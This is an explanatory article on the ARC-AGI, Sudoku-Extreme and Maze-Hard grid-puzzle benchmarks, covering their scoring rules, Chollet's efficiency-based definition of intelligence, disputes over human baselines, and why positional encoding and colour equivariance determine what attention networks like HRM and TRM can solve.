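# What ARC-AGI, Sudoku and Maze Benchmarks Measure, and Why Position and Colour Matter in Them

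## The three puzzles and how a network reads them

ARC-AGI, Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are collections of grid puzzles that researchers use to test reasoning in AI. The solver gets a grid containing a few kinds of symbol and has to return another grid. The puzzles require no language and hardly any knowledge of the world. The solution depends on where each symbol is and which cells hold the same symbol. For example, all blank cells in a Sudoku look the same, but one may need a 4 and its neighbour a 7.

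The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019 as a test of how efficiently a system picks up new skills. The other two benchmarks date from June 2025, when Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started the practice of using all three together in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which presented a small neural network called HRM. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts example by example. They wanted to show that a network with 27 million weights, far fewer than a language model has, could learn hard puzzles from about 1,000 examples apiece without first training on text. ARC-AGI supplied puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. For puzzles that need long searches with much backtracking, they built a harder Sudoku collection, because they judged the existing ones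 too easy, and kept only mazes with long routes from a known generator. The language models they tried solved none of the new Sudokus or mazes. Four months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) ran a still smaller network, TRM, on the same puzzles in *Less is More*. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) names Sudoku, Maze and ARC-AGI as the benchmarks that work of this kind mostly uses.

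### What the solver gets and what counts as right

An ARC-AGI task opens with demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. Each task has two or more pairs, with a median of three, followed by one or more test inputs for which the solver must construct the output (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A grid can be any rectangle up to 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and a program reads as numbers. In an invented example, the demonstration inputs might show scattered coloured cells, and the outputs the same cells dropped to the bottom of their columns. The solver then has to drop the cells in a test input, where the cells and colours are different. Tasks come with no written instructions, and every task has a different rule.

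The solver has two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if the whole output grid is correct, including its dimensions. Researchers call this score pass@2. *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks in the public part of ARC-AGI-1, and 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks in the public part of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor from 2025. Chollet and colleagues hold back further sets of 120 tasks for official ARC-AGI-2 scores.

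In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, every column and every 3×3 block contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. Sudoku-Extreme uses the same rules but harder puzzles. Wang and colleagues point out that elementary techniques suffice for the collection most common in research. Puzzles with only 17 clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution, look harder than they are, because such sparse clues have to be very informative and often lead straight to the next digit. To make a harder dataset, Wang and colleagues combined the easy collections with about three million puzzles that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult. They measured difficulty by counting how often a good solving program had to make a guess and later undo it. The average was 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade Sudokus.

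The benchmark takes 1,000 puzzles from this pool for training and 422,786 for testing. Wang and colleagues made sure that no test puzzle can be produced from a training puzzle by, for example, renaming its digits or rearranging its rows. Most researchers, however, use these same changes to make a thousand variants of each training puzzle, so they train on roughly a million boards. Each puzzle has one solution, and a prediction must match it in all 81 cells.

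Maze-Hard has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each 30 cells by 30. Each cell is a wall, open floor, the start or the goal, and the answer is the same grid with a shortest route marked on it. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. Crossing an empty grid of that size between opposite corners takes only 58 steps, so these routes double back a good deal. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the symbols have fixed roles, so a wall cannot be swapped with a start point the way one Sudoku digit can be swapped with another.

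The dataset stores one path per maze, and an answer has to match it cell for cell, so a different path of the same length counts as an error. This is stricter than the description given by Wang and colleagues, who call an answer correct if the path is valid and as short as possible. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) reproduced every stored path with an ordinary search program that breaks ties in a fixed order (down, left, right, up). They also show a maze in which two routes reach the goal in 111 steps, but only one is scored as correct.

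Such ties are common. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), a single Maze-Hard maze can have between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ equally short paths. The count grows quickly because it doubles at every spot where the route can pass an obstacle on either side without getting longer. Fourteen such spots give 16,384 paths, and 33 give more than eight billion.

The strict rule lowers the networks' scores by about seven points. Chen and colleagues' network matched the stored path in 87.37% of test mazes but found some shortest path in 94.07%. For TRM, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports 83.8% and 90.8%. The gap is oddly small. A solver that chose at random among ten thousand shortest paths would almost never match the stored one, yet about 93% of the shortest paths from Chen and colleagues' network were the stored ones. The network must have learned most of the tie-breaking order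 from its training mazes, as well as how to find paths. That order has nothing to do with mazes as such, and it depends on direction. If a maze is turned by 90 degrees, the search program may well mark a different route. A language model that has never trained on these mazes has had no chance to learn the order, so it would lose points under the same scoring.

*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) therefore introduced a replacement, Maze-Unique, in which every maze has exactly one shortest path. The new mazes branch like a tree, with only one route from start to goal, so they no longer test whether a solver can compare the lengths of different routes. Scores on Maze-Hard and Maze-Unique are not comparable.

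None of these benchmarks gives credit for a nearly correct grid, so the scores are harsher than they may look. Suppose a network got each cell right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete 0.99⁸¹ of its Sudokus, about 44%, and 0.99⁹⁰⁰ of its mazes, about one in 8,500. Real errors come in clusters, so these figures show only the scale of the effect. In *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) rounded the numbers inside a trained TRM to four bits each. The network still filled about a quarter of the Sudoku cells correctly, but the share of puzzles it solved completely fell from 84.1% to 0.0%.

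### From a grid to a row of vectors

HRM, TRM and their relatives do not take in a grid as a picture. They take in a sequence of tokens, the units of input to a network, and here one token is one cell's content written as a number. A grid of two rows and three columns is enough to show the conversion:

```
0 3 0
3 0 5
```

Reading row by row gives the sequence 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 5. Read the same way, a Sudoku becomes 81 tokens and a maze becomes 900. ARC grids vary in size, so Wang and colleagues pad each sequence to 900 tokens, the length of a full 30×30 grid.

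Flattening a grid into a sequence changes which cells are next to each other. The 3 that begins the second row is directly below the 0 that begins the first, but it comes three places later in the sequence. In a maze, the cell below comes 30 places later. The last cell of one row and the first cell of the next are on opposite edges of the grid, but become neighbours in the sequence.

The numbers are only labels, and a network that did arithmetic on them would wrongly treat colour 3 as more than colour 2. The network therefore starts by looking up each number in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every symbol. With vectors of length two, 0 might become (0.1, 0.9), 3 might become (0.7, −0.2) and 5 might become (−0.4, 0.5). Training sets these values, and in TRM each vector has 512 of them. The small grid is now a row of six vectors, and the second and fourth are identical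 because both cells hold a 3. At the output, the network turns each cell's final vector into a score for every possible symbol and outputs the symbol with the highest score.

In between, cells have to affect one another, or the network could never take account of the other digits in a row. In a transformer, the type of network behind both language models and HRM, attention does this work. From the vector of each token *i* the network computes three further vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

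*aᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens. The output for token *i* is the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ *aᵢⱼvⱼ*. In Sudoku, a useful pattern would give a blank cell large weights on the filled cells in its row, column and block.

But the formula uses only what the tokens hold and has no information about rows, columns or blocks. In the small grid, the two cells with a 3 start from the same vector, so they have the same query. Attention compares that query with the same six keys for both cells, so they get the same weights and the same output. Further layers of attention cannot separate them, because each layer starts from two equal vectors. In a Sudoku, all blank cells carry the same symbol, so such a network would have to write the same digit into all of them. In a maze, it would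 have to mark either all of the open floor as path or none of it.

Positional encoding gives the network the missing information about place. The simplest method has a different vector for each place in the sequence and adds it to the vector of the token there. HRM and TRM use rotary encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, each giving a point in a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's place. If the query at place *m* turns by *mθ* and the key at place *n* by *nθ*, their dot product depends on the places only through the difference *n* − *m*. The network can then learn that in a maze "30 places later" means "directly below".

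The network must still learn the grid's width from examples. Chen and colleagues avoid this by rotating half of the numbers in each query and key according to the row and half according to the column, so whether two cells share a column is encoded from the start. Position can also be built into the weights. In one version of TRM, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a layer that mixes tokens using weights tied to their positions, so the first cell always affects the second through the same weights, whatever the two cells contain. This layer worked better than attention on 81-cell Sudoku grids but worse on 900-cell grids.

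### Rules to find, rules to apply, routes to search

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) sorts these benchmarks into constraint satisfaction, path finding and abstract transformation, and other researchers use similar categories. A person solving a Sudoku knows the rule, and the difficulty is in applying 27 constraints at once, one for each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks. Each cell shares a constraint with 20 others, and a wrong guess may not produce a contradiction until many cells later.

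Finding a shortest path is more mechanical. Breadth-first search, the usual method, labels the start 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on until it reaches the goal, then follows the labels back down to the start. No step requires a guess, but there are many steps, and on Maze-Hard the labels pass 110 before the search ends.

In ARC, by contrast, finding the rule is harder than applying it. Once someone has seen that the coloured cells drop to the bottom, dropping them is easy. Some experimental results fit this description. Wang and colleagues found that letting HRM compute for longer on each puzzle helped on Sudoku but barely helped on ARC-AGI, which they attributed to ARC solutions needing only a few transformations. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared their own network, which applies one block of layers repeatedly, with a network that has no such repetition.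 The repeating network solved 98.41% of Sudokus against 18.30%, and 84.70% of mazes against 8.00%. On ARC-AGI-1 the difference was much smaller, 59.50% against 33.50% with two attempts. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but long chains of steps do seem to matter most in Sudoku and mazes, as one would expect.

The contrast between known and unknown rules applies to people and to language models, which have read the rules of Sudoku many times, but not to a small network that starts from random weights. That network has to learn the rules from puzzles and their solutions. In Sudoku, it has to learn that the first nine tokens belong together, that tokens 1, 10 and 19 also belong together, and that no digit may occur twice in such a group. In the mazes, it has to learn what a wall is, that shorter paths are better, and how to break ties. All three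 benchmarks therefore require induction. In Sudoku and the mazes, the network learns the rules once, during training, and every test puzzle follows them, whereas each ARC task has a new rule and about three examples to find it from.

Even this distinction is less firm in practice. HRM and TRM train on the demonstration pairs of the same ARC tasks they are later tested on, with a learned label attached to each grid to identify its task, so much of their rule-finding in ARC also happens during training.

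## What the designers meant to test and how people do

Chollet designed ARC around the question of how much practice a solver has had. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing when they picked a game, built a system that beat people at it, and counted the win as progress towards intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but that knowledge was of little use outside similar board games. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a program may have reached the same skill some other way.

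Chollet describes two other ways and calls both "buying" skill. Developers can write their own knowledge into the program or give it more training data. His extreme case of the second is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

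### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and later experience. In his account, an intelligent system uses training examples of a task to produce a "skill program", a fixed procedure for handling new cases. In ARC, the skill program is the rule that turns input grids into output grids, and Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that finds the rule rather than to the rule itself.

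To put this into symbols, he needs a measure of knowledge, and he takes it from algorithmic information theory. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it has *t* to work from. If *t* already contains everything in *s*, then *H*(*s* | *t*) is close to zero. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, *F* the shortest program that gets all the training examples right, and *B* the system before training. In slightly lighter notation than Chollet's, the definition uses three quantities, each a fraction of the length of *S*:

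Priors: *P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *B*)] / *H*(*S*)

Experience: *E* = Σₜ [*H*(*S* | *Bₜ*) − *H*(*S* | *Bₜ*, *dₜ*)] / *H*(*S*)

Generalisation difficulty: *G* = *H*(*S* | *F*, *B*) / *H*(*S*)

*P* is the share of the solution that the system contains before it sees any example. *E* is the sum of how much the system, in its state *Bₜ*, could learn from the data *dₜ* at each training step. Data that the system has already absorbed add nothing to *E*, but data that it failed to absorb count again if they are repeated.

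*G* is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the examples. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. Suppose −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which fails if the next point is −0.1 and is labelled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Tasks where the simplest fit fails more often demand more adaptation.

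The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks is then the average, over those tasks, of

*ω* · *θ* · Σ_C *p*(*C*) · *G* / (*P* + *E*)

*θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value placed on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

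Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and the system starts with 40 of them and gets the other 60 from the demonstrations, so *P* is 0.4 and *E* is 0.6. If the simplest program that fits the demonstrations leaves 30 bits unaccounted for, *G* is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.3. A slower system with the same start might need to see the demonstrations three times, learning nothing on the first two passes. Its *E* is 1.8, and its fraction drops to 0.3 / (0.4 + 1.8), or about 0.14. If a system's developers have built in the entire solution, *G* is zero, so the fraction for this task is zero however well the system performs.

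Nobody can calculate these values for a real system, because no program can compute *H* in general. Chollet presents the formula as one useful definition among several, and as a guide to designing tests.

### How the definition shaped ARC

A test built on this definition should give the solver little experience of each task, keep its prior knowledge to a known minimum and require it to adapt. ARC limits experience by showing only a few demonstrations.

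Every task has a new rule to keep the developers' own intelligence from contributing to the score. Since the 1960s, programmers have been able to beat IQ tests by working out the solutions themselves and writing them into a program. Chollet wanted tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, so he kept 200 of the 600 original evaluation tasks hidden. He also had most tasks made by hand, because if a program had generated them all, a developer could have reconstructed it and solved every task.

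Prior knowledge is harder to control, since every solver starts with some. Chollet listed what the tasks assume and tried to keep the list close to what all people share. He drew on core knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology in which humans have four basic systems of expectations. These cover objects and how they move, agents and their goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry. Chollet and colleagues say that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. ARC leaves out language and learned symbols such as arrows, and its tasks rarely involve quantities above ten.

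In a grid, most core knowledge is about where cells are and which of them match. An object is a group of cells that touch or share a colour. It may slide until it hits another object, or continue behind something that partly covers it. Geometry includes symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside an outline. Even goals are shown this way, for example by a line that turns at obstacles on its way to a target.

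Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled what innate knowledge consists of, and that he had not shown ARC scores to predict anything outside the test. The format controls for experience by limiting the demonstrations for each task, but it can't limit what a system has trained on beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and now runs the benchmark, concedes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a model trained on millions of generated tasks could cover the space of ARC tasks densely enough to need little adaptation.

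### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes more immediate problems with the first version. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search, trying huge numbers of combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fitted the demonstrations. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave entrants a little information about the tasks. The public evaluation tasks were easier than the hidden ones, so scores on the two sets were not directly comparable. Very able people could solve over 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the benchmark could not distinguish higher levels of ability.

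For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed from the evaluation sets every task that a 2020 entry had solved. They then compared the remaining tasks and removed pairs that a single program would probably solve. Using results from human testers, they divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public and hidden sets differed by no more than one percentage point. They also began to report cost. The 2019 formula ignores computation, though Chollet mentioned that it could be added, and a brute-force search can look efficient if nobody counts the computation it uses. On its *ARC-AGI-2* page, ARC Prize promises to report a cost figure with every score.

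The tasks became more complicated, with larger grids and more objects. The designers chose the new difficulties after studying where AI systems failed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) summary describes systems in early 2025 that could consistently find a single rule and apply it to the whole grid. They struggled when several rules interacted or when a rule changed with its context, and they did not treat symbols as standing for anything.

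In one multi-step task, the solver has to place objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one ended up. In another, which has a context-dependent rule, the solver has to pull shapes out of the grid and stack them at the side, on the left or right depending on the colour of each shape's outline. In a third, the grid contains a key of coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes, and the solver has to give each remaining shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The colours have no fixed meaning in this task, because a different key would give the same shapes different colours.

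### How people do

Chollet's first check that people could solve ARC involved three people with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each task. Two people later tried the 100 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. Five people is a small sample, and three of them had high IQs.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger study with 1,729 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received five random tasks from either the 400 training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks, so about ten people tried each task. Workers drew their answers in a grid editor and had three attempts, with no feedback except "right" or "wrong". On average they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number that AI systems now get, the averages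 were 72.6% and 60.2%. A quarter of the evaluation group dropped out early. Counting their missing tasks as failures lowers the 64.2% to 55.9%, while counting them as successes raises it to 68.9%.

The participants behind these averages must have differed a lot in ability or effort. In the evaluation group, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If every participant had had a 64% chance of solving each of five tasks, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Dropouts account for only part of this difference, since it is easier to get everything right or everything wrong on one or two tasks.

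Pay and supervision may matter too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the ARC training tasks to two groups. Forty people recruited through a university job board, who earned $30 each and were supervised over a video call, solved about 90%. The other group, 220 online workers who earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents per solved task, solved about 80%, even though the researchers had excluded everyone who solved ten tasks or fewer. The groups also came from different populations, so the experiment can't separate effort from ability. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021), the first published study, also found an average of 80%, on 40 tasks.

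The designers of ARC-AGI-2 tested 407 people in person in San Diego, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of these inputs belonged to candidate tasks that the designers later removed. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. At this screening stage, solving one test input counted as solving the task, even if the task had several. Success had no clear relationship with occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, which supports the claim that the tasks need no specialist knowledge.

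*ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The published measurements don't fit these figures well. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report an average of about 160 seconds. On ARC-AGI-1, LeGris and colleagues' participants took over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six and a half on evaluation tasks, including the time to draw the answer. As a rough measure of thinking time, the researchers added up only the pauses of five seconds or more on the way to a correct answer, and got 66 seconds for training tasks and 97 for evaluation tasks. The studies differed in participants, pay and software, so their times don't give an exact ratio, but they give little support to a tenfold difference.

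### Solved by someone, or by most people

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. This means that at least two people solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. The score was almost guaranteed because the designers had removed the tasks that failed this condition.

When a panel passes a task if at least two members solve it, the panel can score far higher than its average member. Suppose nine people try each task, and each independently has an even chance of solving it. The probability that fewer than two succeed is 10/512, so the panel passes 98% of the tasks, although its average member solves half. On *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, people likewise scored 96% by the two-person measure but 69% on average.

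The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the leaderboard should show a much lower human score. Based on a chart in the designers' paper, it estimates that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 leaderboard tasks. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people tried each task, which puts the average at 53% or less. The designers give higher averages, 66% of attempted test inputs and 75% when they group the results by task, but the essay attributes the 75% to the easier public training tasks. When the benchmark came out, eWeek reported a human average of 60% from ARC Prize.

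According to the essay, a very hard task can also pass the two-person rule by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, two or more will succeed about 26% of the time. Some tasks may also have more than one reasonable answer. ARC Prize (2025) acknowledges that certain tasks are deliberately ambiguous and gives this as a reason for allowing two attempts. But if a task had three equally good answers, even a perfect solver with two attempts would fail it a third of the time.

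LeGris and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in their study of the first version, which distinguishes performance from competence. An average score measures performance, which is how well internet workers do at a certain rate of pay and could change with better incentives or a different group. Competence is whether people can solve the task at all. Of the 800 public tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person and more than 90% by at least three, although only about ten people tried each. The tasks can't require a rare talent if a group of ten internet workers nearly always includes someone who can solve them.

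The averages for ARC-AGI-2 probably understate what people can do, for a reason the essay gives. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they had an incentive to skip anything that looked hard. The designers counted any task viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, even if the participant then skipped it.

The competence argument defends the tasks well, because if several ordinary people have solved a task that a system fails, the fault is probably not in the task. But the argument is a poor reason to put a human score of 100% next to a machine's, because a single system then has to match the pooled successes of some 400 people. A single person is a fairer comparison, and estimates for an average participant range from about 50% to 75%, depending on which tasks are counted. The same problem arose with ARC-AGI-3, whose first human baseline was the second-best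 player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* has since revised that baseline.

### What Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard are for

The other two benchmarks come from Wang and colleagues' interest in computational depth, the number of steps a network can carry out one after another before it has to answer. They argue that a standard transformer can't, on its own, run a procedure whose length grows with the problem, because it has a fixed number of layers. Language models get round this by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, but Wang and colleagues call that a crutch because one wrong step can ruin everything after it.

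The designers chose Sudokus that take long searches and mazes with long routes because these would expose a network's lack of depth. On a larger collection of the same hard Sudokus, making a transformer wider did not improve its results. Adding layers helped, but the gains levelled off well short of a full solution. This is decent evidence that the Sudokus test depth, at least among networks that answer without writing out their steps.

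Neither Sudoku nor mazes would meet Chollet's requirements for a test of intelligence. Developers know the rules in advance and can write a short search program that solves every puzzle, so they can get a perfect score by building in their own knowledge. They can also improve a system's skill with more training data, because new Sudokus and mazes are easy to generate. Chollet's guidelines advise against tasks for which developers can produce new data at will. Limiting the training set to 1,000 puzzles does little to prevent this in Sudoku, because most researchers make a thousand variants of each puzzle.

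## Why the answer depends on position and colour

Researchers can make so many variants of a Sudoku because the solution changes in step with the puzzle. If every 1 becomes a 4 and every 4 becomes a 1, the same exchange turns the old solution into the new one. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant under a change *π* if, for every input *X*,

*f*(*π*(*X*)) = *π*(*f*(*X*))

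Here *X* is a puzzle and *f*(*X*) is its solution. The left side means changing the puzzle and then solving it, and the right side means solving the original puzzle and then changing the solution. Both must give the same grid. Invariance is a different property, *f*(*π*(*X*)) = *f*(*X*), where the change does not affect the output. For instance, relabelling the digits in a Sudoku does not change the number of blank cells.

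A 4×4 Sudoku is small enough to check by hand. Each row, column and 2×2 block contains the digits 1 to 4:

```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
2 1 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

If the first two cells of the top row are blank, the first must be a 1, because its column already has a 3, a 2 and a 4. Similarly, the second must be a 2. If we exchange 1 and 4 throughout the puzzle, the top row ends in 3 1 instead of 3 4, and the missing digits become 4 and 2, which is the original answer with 1 and 4 exchanged.

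The change *π* can also move the contents of cells. Swapping the puzzle's top two rows swaps the same rows in the solution, which remains valid. But swapping the second and third rows makes the solution invalid, because it puts 2 1 directly below 1 2 in the top left block, which then contains both digits twice.

A neural network is also a function from grids to grids, and its architecture gives it certain equivariances. A network with an equivariance that the puzzle lacks will get some puzzles wrong however long it trains. If the puzzle has an equivariance that the network lacks, the network can still find the right answers, but it has to learn the symmetry from examples. HRM and TRM would have the first problem with positions if they had no positional encoding, and they have the second problem with symbols.

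### Attention without positional encoding

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* states a proposition about networks of this type: without positional encoding, they are equivariant under every rearrangement of the cells, including those that ruin a Sudoku. The main step of the proof concerns attention, and *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) sets it out in a few lines. Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix *X*, and let *Q*, *K* and *V* contain their queries, keys and values. In this notation, the attention formula given earlier becomes

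*A*(*X*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*QK*ᵀ is the table of comparisons, and softmax turns each row into weights. Multiplying *X* by a permutation matrix *P* rearranges the tokens. *P* has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

1. The queries, keys and values become *PQ*, *PK* and *PV*, the same vectors in a new order.
2. The table becomes *PQK*ᵀ*P*ᵀ, which has the same entries with its rows and columns in the new order.
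3. Softmax works on each row separately, so the table of weights *S* becomes *PSP*ᵀ.
4. The output is *PSP*ᵀ*PV*. Since *P*ᵀ*P* cancels out, this equals *PSV*, or *PA*(*X*), the old output in the new order.

The other layers process each token separately, so they can't introduce a difference between positions. Applying the same layers many times, as HRM and TRM do, doesn't introduce one either. The result holds only if the network's initial state, which it then improves, is the same for every cell, because a state that differed between cells would act as a positional encoding.

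Now let *π* swap the first two cells of the 4×4 Sudoku. Both are blank, so the swap leaves the puzzle as it was, and *π*(*X*) = *X*. Therefore

*f*(*X*) = *f*(*π*(*X*)) = *π*(*f*(*X*))

The output has to stay the same when its first two cells trade places, so both must hold the same digit, but the correct digits are 1 and 2. At best, training on this puzzle can teach the network to give 1 and 2 equal scores in both cells. If the network then picked randomly between them in each cell, it would fill both correctly one time in four.

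If the network writes the same digit into all 64 blanks of a full-size Sudoku with 17 clues, at most nine of them can be right, because each digit occurs nine times in a solution. It would also write that digit into the blanks of any other puzzle with the same clue digits in different places, because the two puzzles are rearrangements of each other.

In a maze, such a network can only mark all of the open floor or none of it. Marking all of it is right only when the maze is a single corridor without side branches, and marking none is never right on Maze-Hard. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) likens an image, as such a network receives it, to a bag of pixels.

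*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives the general rule behind these failures. Let Stab(*x*) be the set of transformations that leave *x* unchanged. An equivariant function can turn *x* into *y* only if Stab(*y*) includes everything in Stab(*x*), so the output has at least as much symmetry as the input. The observation comes from *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020), which links it to Curie's principle in physics, that an asymmetry in an effect must already be present in its causes. In that paper's example, a network has to deform a square into a rectangle. A square is the same in both directions, so the network needs extra information to determine which way to stretch it.

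### How much position a network needs

Solving a Sudoku requires knowing which cells share a row, column or block, but not the coordinates of each cell. Mathematicians draw this as a graph with a node for each cell, a line between any two cells that must contain different digits, and a colour for each digit. *SCONE* (Pellizzoni and Weber, 2026) studies networks that work on such graphs.

Even with the graph, a network can run into the problem of the two blanks. If two connected nodes have exactly the same surroundings, a deterministic network that colours all nodes at once has to give them the same colour. Pellizzoni and Weber's network therefore colours one node at a time. Once it has coloured the first node, the two differ because only the second has a coloured neighbour.

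In principle, a Sudoku with a single solution never requires this. If a rearrangement preserves all rows, columns and blocks and leaves the clues unchanged, it turns the solution into a solution of the same puzzle. Since there is only one, the solution must also be unchanged. The correct answer therefore has all the symmetry of the clues, as Xie and Smidt's rule requires. The swap of the two blanks caused trouble because attention without positional encoding is equivariant under it, even though the swap preserves the blocks and rows but not the columns.

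Positional encoding removes this excess symmetry, and some types remove more than others. An absolute encoding gives each place its own vector, so the network has to learn the same pattern separately in each place, as *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* points out. With a relative encoding, such as the rotary one in HRM and TRM, only the distances between cells matter, so a pattern learned in one place can carry over to another. That suits ARC, where a shape may appear anywhere. It suits Sudoku less well, because the third and fourth cells of a row are as close together as the first and second, but only the first and second share a block. A network with relative encoding has to find the block boundaries some other way, for example from how far the grid extends on each side.

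Language models mostly use a form of attention in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that this form is not equivariant under rearrangement. According to *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025), such models can be trained without positional encoding because of this.

However, the one-way form still gives the two blanks in the example the same output. The first blank can draw only on its own vector, and the second only on two copies of that vector, which average to the same vector. If the last two cells were blank instead, their outputs could differ, because one would draw on 14 clues and one blank and the other on 14 clues and two blanks. A language model also writes its answer one symbol at a time, like Pellizzoni and Weber's network, so when it fills the second blank, it can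 use the 1 it has just written.

### Reverse the row or exchange the colours

In ARC, the solver also has to find out whether position or colour determines the answer. Take an invented task with grids of one row and three cells. In the first demonstration, red-black-blue becomes blue-black-red. At least two rules fit:

| Input | Reverse the row | Exchange red and blue |
|---|---|---|
| red-black-blue | blue-black-red | blue-black-red |
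| red-red-blue | blue-red-red | blue-blue-red |
| blue-black-black | black-black-blue | red-black-black |

A second demonstration with the input red-red-blue would rule out one of them. Without it, a solver given the test input blue-black-black would have two reasonable answers that differ in two of the three cells.

Reversing the row moves each cell's contents to the opposite position whatever their colour, so the rule is equivariant under every recolouring. The colour exchange is equivariant under every rearrangement of the cells, because each cell's new colour depends only on its old one.

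A network without positional encoding could therefore learn the exchange perfectly. It would fail at reversing the row, because the test input has two black cells and only one of them should become blue.

A network that treats all colours alike has the opposite weakness, since it can't choose between colours that are missing from its input. Suppose it receives only the test input blue-black-black, without demonstrations or a task label. The input contains no red or green, so swapping those two colours doesn't change it. By the same argument as for the two blanks, the network must give red and green equal scores in every cell. It needs information from outside the test input to turn blue into red.

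Many real ARC tasks combine position and colour. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a task called "Color the Boxes", in which light blue lines divide the grid into nine boxes. In the output, the top box is red, the bottom blue, the right green, the left yellow, the middle magenta and the corners black. The boxes all look the same in the input, so the solver has to use their positions, but the task's choice of colour for each side is arbitrary.

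### What recolouring changes and what it leaves alone

The answer to an ARC task depends on which cells share a colour and which colours the rule singles out, such as the red and blue in the exchange. The choice of colours is otherwise arbitrary, so recolouring the whole task consistently only recolours the answer in the same way.

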